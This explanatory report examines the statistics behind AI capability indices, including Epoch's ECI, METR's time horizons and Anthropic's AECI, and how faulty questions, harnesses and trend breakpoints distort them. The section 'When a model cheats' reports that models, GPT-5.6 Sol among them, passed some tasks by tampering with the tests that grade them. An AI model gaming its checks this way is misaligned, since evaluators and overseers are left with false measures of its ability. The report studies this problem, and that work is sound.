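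Domain scores can't show which field is advancing fastest, because Epoch's method scales them all to rise at the general ECI's overall pace. A sudden jump in one field would still be visible. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a leap only in hacking would barely change a model's general score. Epoch therefore added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted the index to produce a Cyber ECI.

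Even with its added assumptions, the independent four-axis rebuild of the ECI reached a second solution in four of its ten runs, and this solution fitted the scores equally well. Both solutions had the same axes (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests), but they gave different estimates of how good the human comparison groups and 18 older or smaller AI models were at long practical tasks. The leading models' positions were the same in both, but the projected dates for overtaking some human groups differed by months or years.

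An index maker can publish domain scores alongside the general score and flag models whose domain scores differ widely. Replacing the general score with several scores would describe specialized models better, but the data needed for each new score often don't exist.

### Diversity costs stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that including more varied benchmarks tends to make an index less stable, although one might expect the opposite. They treated a benchmark suite as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some suites average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking of the models, for example by counting how often one model beats another.

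For suites that use only rankings, a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible pattern of rankings.
- No single task dictates the overall result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models took part.

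The last condition fails in practice. Zhang and Hardt's example ranks models A, B and C on nine tasks, then adds a fourth model, D.

| Number of tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B are tied with ten head-to-head wins each. Adding D puts B ahead by 19 wins to 16, although the order of A, B and C on each task is unchanged, because B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six.

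The theorem doesn't cover suites that average scores, but these have a related weakness. If someone replaces half of a task's correct answers with random ones, the models should keep their order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink by half, which halves the task's influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt count this replacement as an irrelevant change because it doesn't alter the models' relative performance.

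They measured instability as how far such changes could move models in the overall ranking, and compared it with diversity, which is how much the models' rankings differ between tasks. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings are random. Across seven suites that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, more diverse suites tended to be less stable. No suite achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than the straight line between a suite that repeats one task, which is perfectly stable, and one with random rankings. On HELM, a widely used suite that ranks models by how often they beat other models, adding the weaker 80% of models changed the order of the top 20%.

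Their measure is based on a search for the most damaging irrelevant changes, so everyday changes should do less harm. Even so, adding a single model can change the order of the others. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on each of 57 subjects by accuracy, speed and length of answer. In high-school world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already there, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

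Gordienko and colleagues also showed that the impossibility disappears if the rankings have enough structure. One sufficient condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. That held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested. Faster models are often less accurate, so an index made only of capability tests should have fewer conflicts between its rankings.

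The stability of a model's rank also depends on how high it ranks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines how many tasks a developer would have to target with special training to change a model's rank. Models that already scored well typically needed to improve on fewer tasks, so the risk was greatest among the top models. The paper did not identify one way of combining scores as the safest.

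The Artificial Analysis index averages test scores, so for most of the tests, adding a new model can't change how the older models rank against each other. AA-Briefcase is an exception because it rates models by comparing their work head to head. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model enters the index.

### The same model in two harnesses

A surprising score can also come from how the test is run. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure.

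If ARC-AGI-3 had a 10% weight in a simple average, the difference would move the average by 3.7 points. In an ECI calculated from ten equally weighted benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI, it would move the score by about three points, or roughly two and a half months of recent progress. ARC-AGI-3 isn't on Epoch's list, so the difference doesn't affect the published ECI.

The score from the standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other models, while the other score shows what Astra can do with software suited to it. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard harness would be a mistake.

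A change of harness distorts comparisons between models less if it affects all models alike. In the Intelligence Index, Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40%. When Artificial Analysis ran them in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they scored 56% and 37%. Both scores fell by three points, so the gap stayed at 19 points.

The wording of questions can have similar effects. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing words while preserving the meaning lowered nearly every model's score. Rankings remained stable on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but less so on two other tests. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier evidence that prompt format can change how models rank.

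An index maker can run every model in the same harness and report results from developers' own harnesses separately. Epoch AI can't do this for the whole ECI because it runs only 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself. It takes results for another 32 from other organisations' leaderboards and relies on developers' reported scores for the remaining 14. Epoch lists like-for-like testing as future work.

### Faulty questions

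Many benchmarks contain questions with wrong answer keys or tests that reject correct work. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, and in 40% of those in the harder Tier 4.

If a model can get no credit for faulty questions, the highest possible score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 is 57%. Epoch therefore rescales the scores so that 57% becomes 100% and 40% becomes about 70%. Epoch has also released a corrected version of FrontierMath, and where a model has scores on both versions, only the new score counts.

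Rescaling requires a good estimate of the error rate, especially near the ceiling. A raw score of 55% becomes 96% if the error rate is 43%, but 92% if it is 40%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that difference changes the implied capability by more than four ECI points. The correction also assumes that models never get credit for a faulty question, but a model may get credit if it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key.

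In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so a rise from 80% to 84% could mean solving all the remaining valid problems. In September, Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed", though it remains on the ECI's list.

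OpenAI chose those problems because models often failed them, so their error rate can't be applied to the other 362. An auditor also needs to check a random sample of the rest to estimate a ceiling for the whole benchmark. After correcting any errors, an index maker should regrade every model, including older ones. Artificial Analysis did this when it allowed more time for SciCode's checks, which had marked some slow but correct programs as failures.

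### Leaked questions

Faulty questions usually lower scores, while leaked ones raise them because a model may remember answers to questions that appeared in its training data. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. Leaks can also make progress look faster than it is, because questions have had more time to spread before newer models are trained.

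The usual defence is to keep the questions or answers private. Such tests made up 20% of Artificial Analysis's index in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors. An index maker can let independent auditors see the questions, or publish old ones once they have been replaced.

Index makers can also compare a model's results on older public questions with its results on new ones of similar difficulty. A large gap suggests that the old questions leaked, and the index makers can then drop them for all models.

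### The best of several settings

Epoch keeps each model's best score across effort settings because it wants to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities. The resulting bias towards lucky scores grows with the number of settings:

| Equally good settings tested | Average bias if each score has a random error of two percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
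| 8 | 2.8 points |

Taking a model's best score across several settings biases its result upward. Adding more benchmarks doesn't reduce this bias, because the same selection happens on each one. A model that should score 72% on every benchmark would gain about 0.6 ECI points if Epoch took the best of five equally good settings. Astra has five effort levels, whereas many older models had only one setting. If testers run more settings for newer models, this bias makes progress look slightly faster than it is.

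The figures in the table are upper limits for errors of that size. If the highest effort setting is clearly the best, it will usually score highest, and luck will have little effect on the result.

An index maker can remove most of the bias by choosing the setting before looking at the results. Artificial Analysis instead lists effort levels as separate entries, such as "GPT-6 Astra (max)", so readers can compare models at similar effort levels. If the best setting isn't obvious in advance, testers can choose it using half of the questions and report the score on the other half.

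## How can a few tasks change a model's time horizon?

A few long tasks can change a leading model's time horizon by several hours. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the 34 tasks in METR's 228-task suite that are publicly available online cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

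METR made that estimate with a suite called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). SWAA, a collection of very short software tasks, supplies 66 of the suite's tasks. HCAST, a broader collection of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, supplies 157, and RE-Bench supplies five long machine-learning research tasks. The suite's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model typically attempts every task eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

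Alexander Barry sets out the calculation in a note that METR published in March 2026. It uses a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length in human working time and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model, so a new model's results can't change an older model's horizon, whereas they can change its ECI score.

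The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. A chance of 80% means odds of four to one, so β × (ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and about a tenth when the slope is 0.6. Opus 4.6 is close to the second case, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

The two horizons are therefore not separate measurements. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the original paper, points out that doing better on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes. He would prefer a more flexible curve, but says METR has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. A 99% horizon would be even harder to measure. Kwa thinks it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty.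 If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times. According to Barry, dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

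The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

### Why the longest tasks matter most

Suppose a model solves 19 of 20 four-minute tasks and 6 of 10 eight-hour tasks. The logistic curve through these two success rates crosses 50% at 17 hours. If the model solves one more of the eight-hour tasks, its horizon rises to 55 hours.

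The jump is so large because the model solves more than half of the longest tasks, so the task length at which its success rate drops below 50% has to be extrapolated. A slightly flatter curve reaches 50% much later. The last column of the table shows what happens if the suite also has ten 80-hour tasks and the model solves two of them.

| Eight-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon | 50% horizon with 80-hour tasks added |
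|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 8 h | 8 h |
| 6 of 10 | 17 h | 11 h |
| 7 of 10 | 55 h | 16 h |

When the suite includes the longer tasks, one extra success adds about four hours to the estimate instead of 38. The first column also shows why the intervals for leading models are so lopsided. One fewer success lowers the estimate by nine hours, while one more triples it.

METR's real suite has many tasks of intermediate length, which stabilize the curve, but few long ones. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. None is longer than 30 hours. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably. It never solved the other five, so there is little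 evidence of where its abilities end.

With so few tasks, the time horizon also depends on which kinds of tasks are long. The LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16. The logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it can't match both success rates. Swapping a few tasks in either group for others of the same length could have changed the horizon a lot.

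### What moved Claude Opus 4.6

Barry used Opus 4.6 as his main test case because it was nearest the end of the suite. He recalculated its horizon under a range of choices he considered reasonable.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | about 10–11 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
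| Give all models the same slope | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Every estimate lies inside METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. But they are all below the published figure of 12 hours, so the differences don't cancel out as random errors would. Judging by these checks alone, the published figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

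Removing the public tasks gives the clearest example of a few tasks changing a model's time horizon. For most models, it moves the 50% horizon by only 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

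Barry concludes that the successes are probably legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. The model also does well on similar tasks, in which it has to improve a measurable result as far as it can. If the successes are legitimate, the 12-hour estimate includes a real strength that many of METR's longest tasks happen to test, and the seven-hour estimate leaves it out. Neither estimate is wrong, but the lower one is a better guide to other kinds of long work.

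### Why better results on easy tasks can lower the horizon

Counting all the short tasks as successes can only improve Opus 4.6's results, yet it shortens the 50% horizon by three hours because of the shape of the curve. In the earlier example, the model solved 95% of the four-minute tasks and 60% of the eight-hour tasks. If it solved 99% of the four-minute tasks instead, the curve would have to fall more steeply to pass through the same 60% at eight hours, so it would reach 50% at about 13 hours instead of 17. The 80% horizon would rise from about 75 minutes to 156.

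Opus 4.6 follows the same pattern. As its 50% horizon falls to nine hours, its 80% horizon almost doubles, to just over two hours. Those figures imply that the slope rises from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

The effect reverses for weaker models. If the model in the example solved only 40% of the eight-hour tasks, better results on short tasks would raise its 50% horizon from 4.5 to 5.4 hours. The horizon then lies between the two groups of tasks, and a steeper curve stays high for longer before it drops. Opus 4.6 was the only model Barry tested whose horizon fell substantially when he counted all the short tasks as successes.

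Failures on easy tasks have a large effect because METR's method penalizes the fitted curve heavily for them. The penalty for a failure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve assigned to it. If the curve predicts success 99.9% of the time, the penalty is ten times as large as it would be at 50%. A few careless mistakes on two-minute tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, even though they provide almost no evidence about how the model would do on a two-day project.

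A mistake in METR's code also flattened the slopes. Until March 2026, the calculation penalised steep slopes (regularisation), which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, for the same reason as in the example. METR then made the penalty negligible, which produced the cuts of up to 20% for recent models.

### Would another curve do better?

Barry tried about ten alternatives. One multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task would matter less. Another used a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve. A third treated failure like death in a medical survival study, where longer exposure brings more risk. Others minimised squared errors, or averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length without assuming a fixed curve shape.

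For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon from these methods was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was twice the lowest. Estimates for most other models varied less because there were many tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

Barry used a leave-one-out check on task families to find out which curve predicts best. For each model and family, he refitted the curve without that model's attempts at those tasks, then compared the curve's predictions for them with the actual results. He left out whole families because tasks in the same family can be almost identical, which would make single tasks too easy to predict.

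A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best on both measures of error. That suggests the differences between models' slopes are mostly noise, and that estimating a separate slope for each model makes predictions worse. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. The shared slope also makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon for every model, so publishing both would add no information.

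The original logistic curve predicted nearly as well, as did several others. But predictions for left-out families mostly test how a curve behaves among tasks the suite already contains. They can't show which curve is right beyond 30 hours, because METR had no tasks that long.

### How long does a task really take?

METR has only a rough idea of how long its tasks take people. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Barry calculates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

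Errors in task lengths don't fully average out, because the largest values in a noisy list are more likely to be overestimates. Many of METR's longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than labelled. A model that succeeds at a ten-hour task labelled as 20 hours gets too much credit.

As a first check, Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours, so that a 20-hour task counted as an eight-hour one. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Absurdly high labels on a few tasks therefore can't explain the long horizons. But the cap doesn't correct smaller errors, such as a two-hour task labelled as six hours.

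Barry's second check was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds noise to the data to estimate the effect of the noise already there. He multiplied the task lengths by random errors, refitted the curve and repeated this 200 times at each noise level. Adding as much noise as the data already contained raised Opus 4.6's horizon by a little over half on average. By extrapolation, removing the existing noise should divide the published horizon by the same factor, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

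This correction is very uncertain. In the simulations, the same amount of extra noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction barely changes the 50% horizon.

The shared-slope curve gave a much lower horizon than METR's usual curve before the noise correction, but the two agree closely after it, at 7 hours 51 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes. Some of the apparent disagreement between curves may therefore come from errors in task lengths.

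METR ignores failed human attempts because people often give up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from outside METR, includes them as evidence of how long tasks take. If someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, the task may well take more than six hours. Including failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, which would undo much of Barry's correction for noise.

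The reanalysis also widens the models' confidence intervals by 14% to reflect uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If METR's workers were consistently faster or slower than the people a reader has in mind, by as much as individual workers typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate.

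### When a model cheats

How METR scores attempts can affect a model's time horizon even more than which tasks it includes. Programs grade the attempts, so a model can sometimes pass without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the test that checks its answer. METR looks for such attempts with keyword searches and AI models, then several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores.

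In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures gives the lowest horizon, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Leaving them out would normally give a horizon in between.

METR's highest figure for Sol is about 24 times its lowest. By comparison, its interval for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 6.5. A bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty caused by cheating because every resample uses the same scoring rule. METR did not consider its figures for Sol robust.

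The range is so wide partly because Sol was near the upper limit of what the suite can measure, where changing a few results can move the horizon by days. A horizon of 71 hours is also more than twice as long as the longest task in TH1.1, and one of 270 hours is more than nine times as long, so both estimates depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Each rule for scoring a cheating attempt has a flaw. Marking it as a failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task honestly. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out can bias the sample if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve. It is best to fix the loophole and run the task again, but this takes time, and a capable model may find another loophole. Until then, publishing the horizon under each rule is more informative than choosing one.

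### What the critics say about the tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay written when METR published its result for Opus 4.5, argues that a developer could raise its model's time horizon if the model got a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting. Overfitting here means training a model so closely on certain kinds of task that the gains don't carry over to others. The LessWrong discussion of Opus 4.5 makes a related point about training on machine-learning code and cybersecurity puzzles. At the time, METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of 2025's progress had occurred.

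The later RE-Bench result for Opus 4.6 confirms that a few long tasks can change a model's time horizon, though METR found no evidence of deliberate gaming. Keeping most tasks private stops models from memorising them, but it does not stop developers from training on similar ones, which Kwa accepts is a problem. Developers can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade, so to avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies do.

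The essay also claims that a model's percentage score on HCAST predicts its horizon well. If so, METR's curve adds little beyond converting a benchmark score into hours. Kwa similarly describes the measure as a way to make benchmark results understandable by comparison with humans. He sees its value in covering several orders of magnitude on one scale. The conversion doesn't remove the benchmark's weaknesses.

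*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models that clearly differ in ability. GPT-4's interval overlaps substantially with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was clearly better. The overlap exaggerates the problem somewhat because, as with the ECI, two models' errors are partly shared. Kwa notes that comparisons between models are a bit more certain than the separate intervals suggest. METR could show this directly by using the same resampled tasks for both models and reporting an interval for the ratio of their horizons. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

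A broader objection is that METR's tasks don't resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Most of his evidence that the tasks are contrived comes from METR's own paper. The tasks don't require cooperation with other people or AI systems, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

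METR agrees with much of this description. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, describes one such comparison. Recent models wrote solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems that passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

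Horizons also differ between fields. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's chance of success, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. Kwa doesn't know why there was no link. A time horizon has little meaning where longer tasks aren't harder for models.

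OpenAI's records of its researchers' work give an idea of the gap between test tasks and real ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these two rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released eight months earlier.

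The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths, and its researchers' tasks were not a fixed test. But Naam offers a plausible reason for the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Test makers who need a program to grade answers tend to choose clear, tidy tasks, and AI does better on those. The mix of tasks also affects OpenAI's own results, since agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

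There is also evidence that METR's number was too low for some kinds of work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from a model with a 12-hour horizon. These projects had unusually precise specifications, which OpenAI's research tasks often lack. A model doesn't have one horizon for all work, so critics and enthusiasts can both find real examples that METR's estimate doesn't predict.

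Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR says that its workers average about five years of relevant experience and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa acknowledges that engineers at leading AI companies would be faster. METR's workers also see each task for the first time, so METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert who knows the project would. This makes the horizons too high for comparing AI with experienced staff, but it affects older and newer models alike.

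An error in the task times could distort the trend only if it grows or shrinks with task length. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, and Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has warned that a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger workers, which the available data can't confirm or rule out. If it did, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the models' progress would look slower than it was.

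### What METR changed in November 2026

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues replaced the old suite with TH2 and reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. TH2's much longer tasks address the most serious weakness of TH1.1. A model's horizon depends much less on any one result when the suite contains tasks that the model usually fails, as in the example with the 80-hour tasks. Easy tasks also can't distort the estimate as much, because the long ones constrain the other end of the curve.

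Longer tasks also make METR rely more on estimates of how long the work would take, because few people will spend weeks on a test task. If those estimates are no better than the old ones, about one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four. Adding tasks reduces the effect of random errors, but if researchers consistently overestimate how long very large projects take, every leading model's horizon will be too high.

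The update also contains a second index, MCI, which METR calculates with a separate model. This makes it a useful check on the problems with slopes and curves that Barry found. If a new AI model leaps ahead on the horizon but not on MCI, the leap may come from the horizon formula. Agreement between the two would reveal less about faulty or unrepresentative tasks, because results from those tasks would distort both indices if both used them.

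METR also responded to the criticism that its tasks are too tidy by adding tasks that require judgement and that people have to assess. Models did much worse on these. In one exercise, Newsroom America reports, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

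These exercises provide information that correcting the old horizon could not. A model could solve every automatically graded task in TH2 and still be unable to design a useful experiment. But human grading adds uncertainty, because the result depends on the graders' standards and how consistently they apply them. To make these results as reliable as the rest of the suite, METR would need several graders for each piece of work, and the graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model produced it.

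## How far can one strong model bend the trend?

One strong model barely changes a trend line fitted to a whole series, but it can double or quadruple the apparent pace if an analyst fits the recent trend to only the last few models. With Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic's rate of progress appeared to rise by a factor of 1.86, 2.00 or 4.28, depending on where the company split the trend.

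### One surprising model among nine

Suppose an analyst has fitted a least-squares line to the index values of some models, and a new model comes out. The trend rate then changes by this amount:

change in rate = e × (x − x̄) / Sxx ÷ (1 + h)

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx

Here e is the new model's height above the old line, and x is its release date. The old series has n models, with an average release date of x̄. Sxx is the sum of the squared gaps between each old date and that average, so it grows quickly as the series gets longer. h measures the new model's leverage. Dividing by 1 + h accounts for the new model pulling the line towards itself, which shrinks the gap between them.

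Suppose eight models come out a quarter of a year apart, all exactly on a line that rises by 13.6 points a year. Their average release date is 0.875 years after the first release, and the squared distances of their dates from that average add up to 2.625 (Sxx). A ninth model comes out a quarter of a year after the eighth and lands 5.8 points above the line. Its date is 1.125 years after the average, so its leverage relative to the first eight, h, is 1/8 + 1.125² / 2.625, or about 0.61. Refitting the line to all nine models raises the rate by 5.8 × 1.125 / (2.625 × (1 + 0.61)), or about 1.5 points a year.

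The effect is much larger if the analyst splits the series and fits a separate line to its last few models.

| How the analyst measures the recent rate | Points a year | Ratio to the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all pairwise rates | 13.6 | 1.0 |
| Line through all nine models | 15.1 | 1.1 |
| Line through the last four | 20.6 | 1.5 |
| Line through the last three | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| Line through the last two | 36.8 | 2.7 |

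The last row involves no averaging. The ninth model is 9.2 points above the eighth, of which 3.4 points were expected and 5.8 were unexpected. Dividing by a quarter of a year multiplies the whole gap by four.

One strong model changes the trend less when the history is longer. With sixteen earlier models instead of eight, the same surprise would add less than half a point a year to the slope of the single line.

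The first row uses the Theil–Sen method, which calculates the rate between every pair of models and takes the median. Nine models make 36 pairs. The new model belongs to only eight of them, so the median still falls among the rates of the 28 old pairs, however high the new model scores. But if progress really had accelerated with the ninth model, the median would not move until the twelfth, a year after the last ordinary release.

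### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's own figures are 13.6 for its earlier trend and 5.8 for Mythos Preview. They come from the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which the company introduced in its *System Card* (2026) for that model. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model.

Anthropic wanted a way to detect acceleration because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. AI would reach one of the policy's thresholds by speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. That corresponds to a slope ratio of 2, provided AI caused the speed-up.

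To build the index, Anthropic copied Epoch's software and added its own test results. The combined data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sources, so a few shared results determine how Claude models compare with other developers' models. An error in those results would matter less for comparing one Claude model with another.

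Anthropic warns that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the public ECI but about 152.5 on Anthropic's AECI, according to the blog post *How good is Mythos?*.

To measure the trend, Anthropic takes each model's highest score across its thinking and effort settings and keeps only the models that set a new record. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later rate by the earlier one. Anthropic did this with three breakpoints, one at each of the three record-setters before Mythos Preview. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* transcribe the rates from its chart:

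| Breakpoint | Earlier rate, points a year | Later rate, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier rate is nearly the same in every row, which supports Anthropic's view that its progress had been steady until then. The later rate more than doubles between the second row and the third. The three ratios range from below 2 to above 2, so whether Anthropic's rate of progress appears to have doubled depends on the choice of breakpoint.

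### A ratio that rests on two months

Mythos Preview is the only model after the last breakpoint. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. The ratio of 4.28 therefore reflects a single step, scaled up to a yearly rate. Taken literally, it means Anthropic made more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months.

Because the gap is so short, small errors in the scores have large effects. A one-point change in Mythos Preview's score changes the later rate by six points a year and the ratio by almost 0.4. When Anthropic re-estimated the model's score in June, its 95% interval ran from 2.7 points below the estimate to 3.9 above it. Errors of that size would lower the ratio by about 1 or raise it by about 1.5, even if Opus 4.6's score were exact.

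The ratio depends just as much on the dates. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9. Staff had an early version from 24 February, and counting from that day would cut the gap to 19 days and raise the ratio to almost 14. That figure would be misleading, because the early version was not the finished model and Opus 4.6 would still be counted from its public date.

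The ratio is also hard for outsiders to reproduce, because Anthropic published the trend as a chart without a table of scores. On the chart, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview look about eight points apart. A straight line between them would rise 48 points a year, which gives a ratio of about three. The difference from Anthropic's ratio may come from the dates it used or from how it joined the two lines.

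### What Anthropic checked

To calculate the error bars in the system card, Anthropic refitted the whole index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of each model's scores. This shows whether a score depends heavily on a few benchmarks. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's range was wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

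These error bars are probably still too narrow. Any two random 80% subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results are similar. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, the standard deviation across such refits is only half the average's true standard error. A range that holds 95% of the refits is then closer to a 68% confidence interval. The index is more complicated than an average, but the same problem applies, and no correction for it is mentioned in the card. With only 100 refits, each end of the range also depends on the two or three most extreme results.

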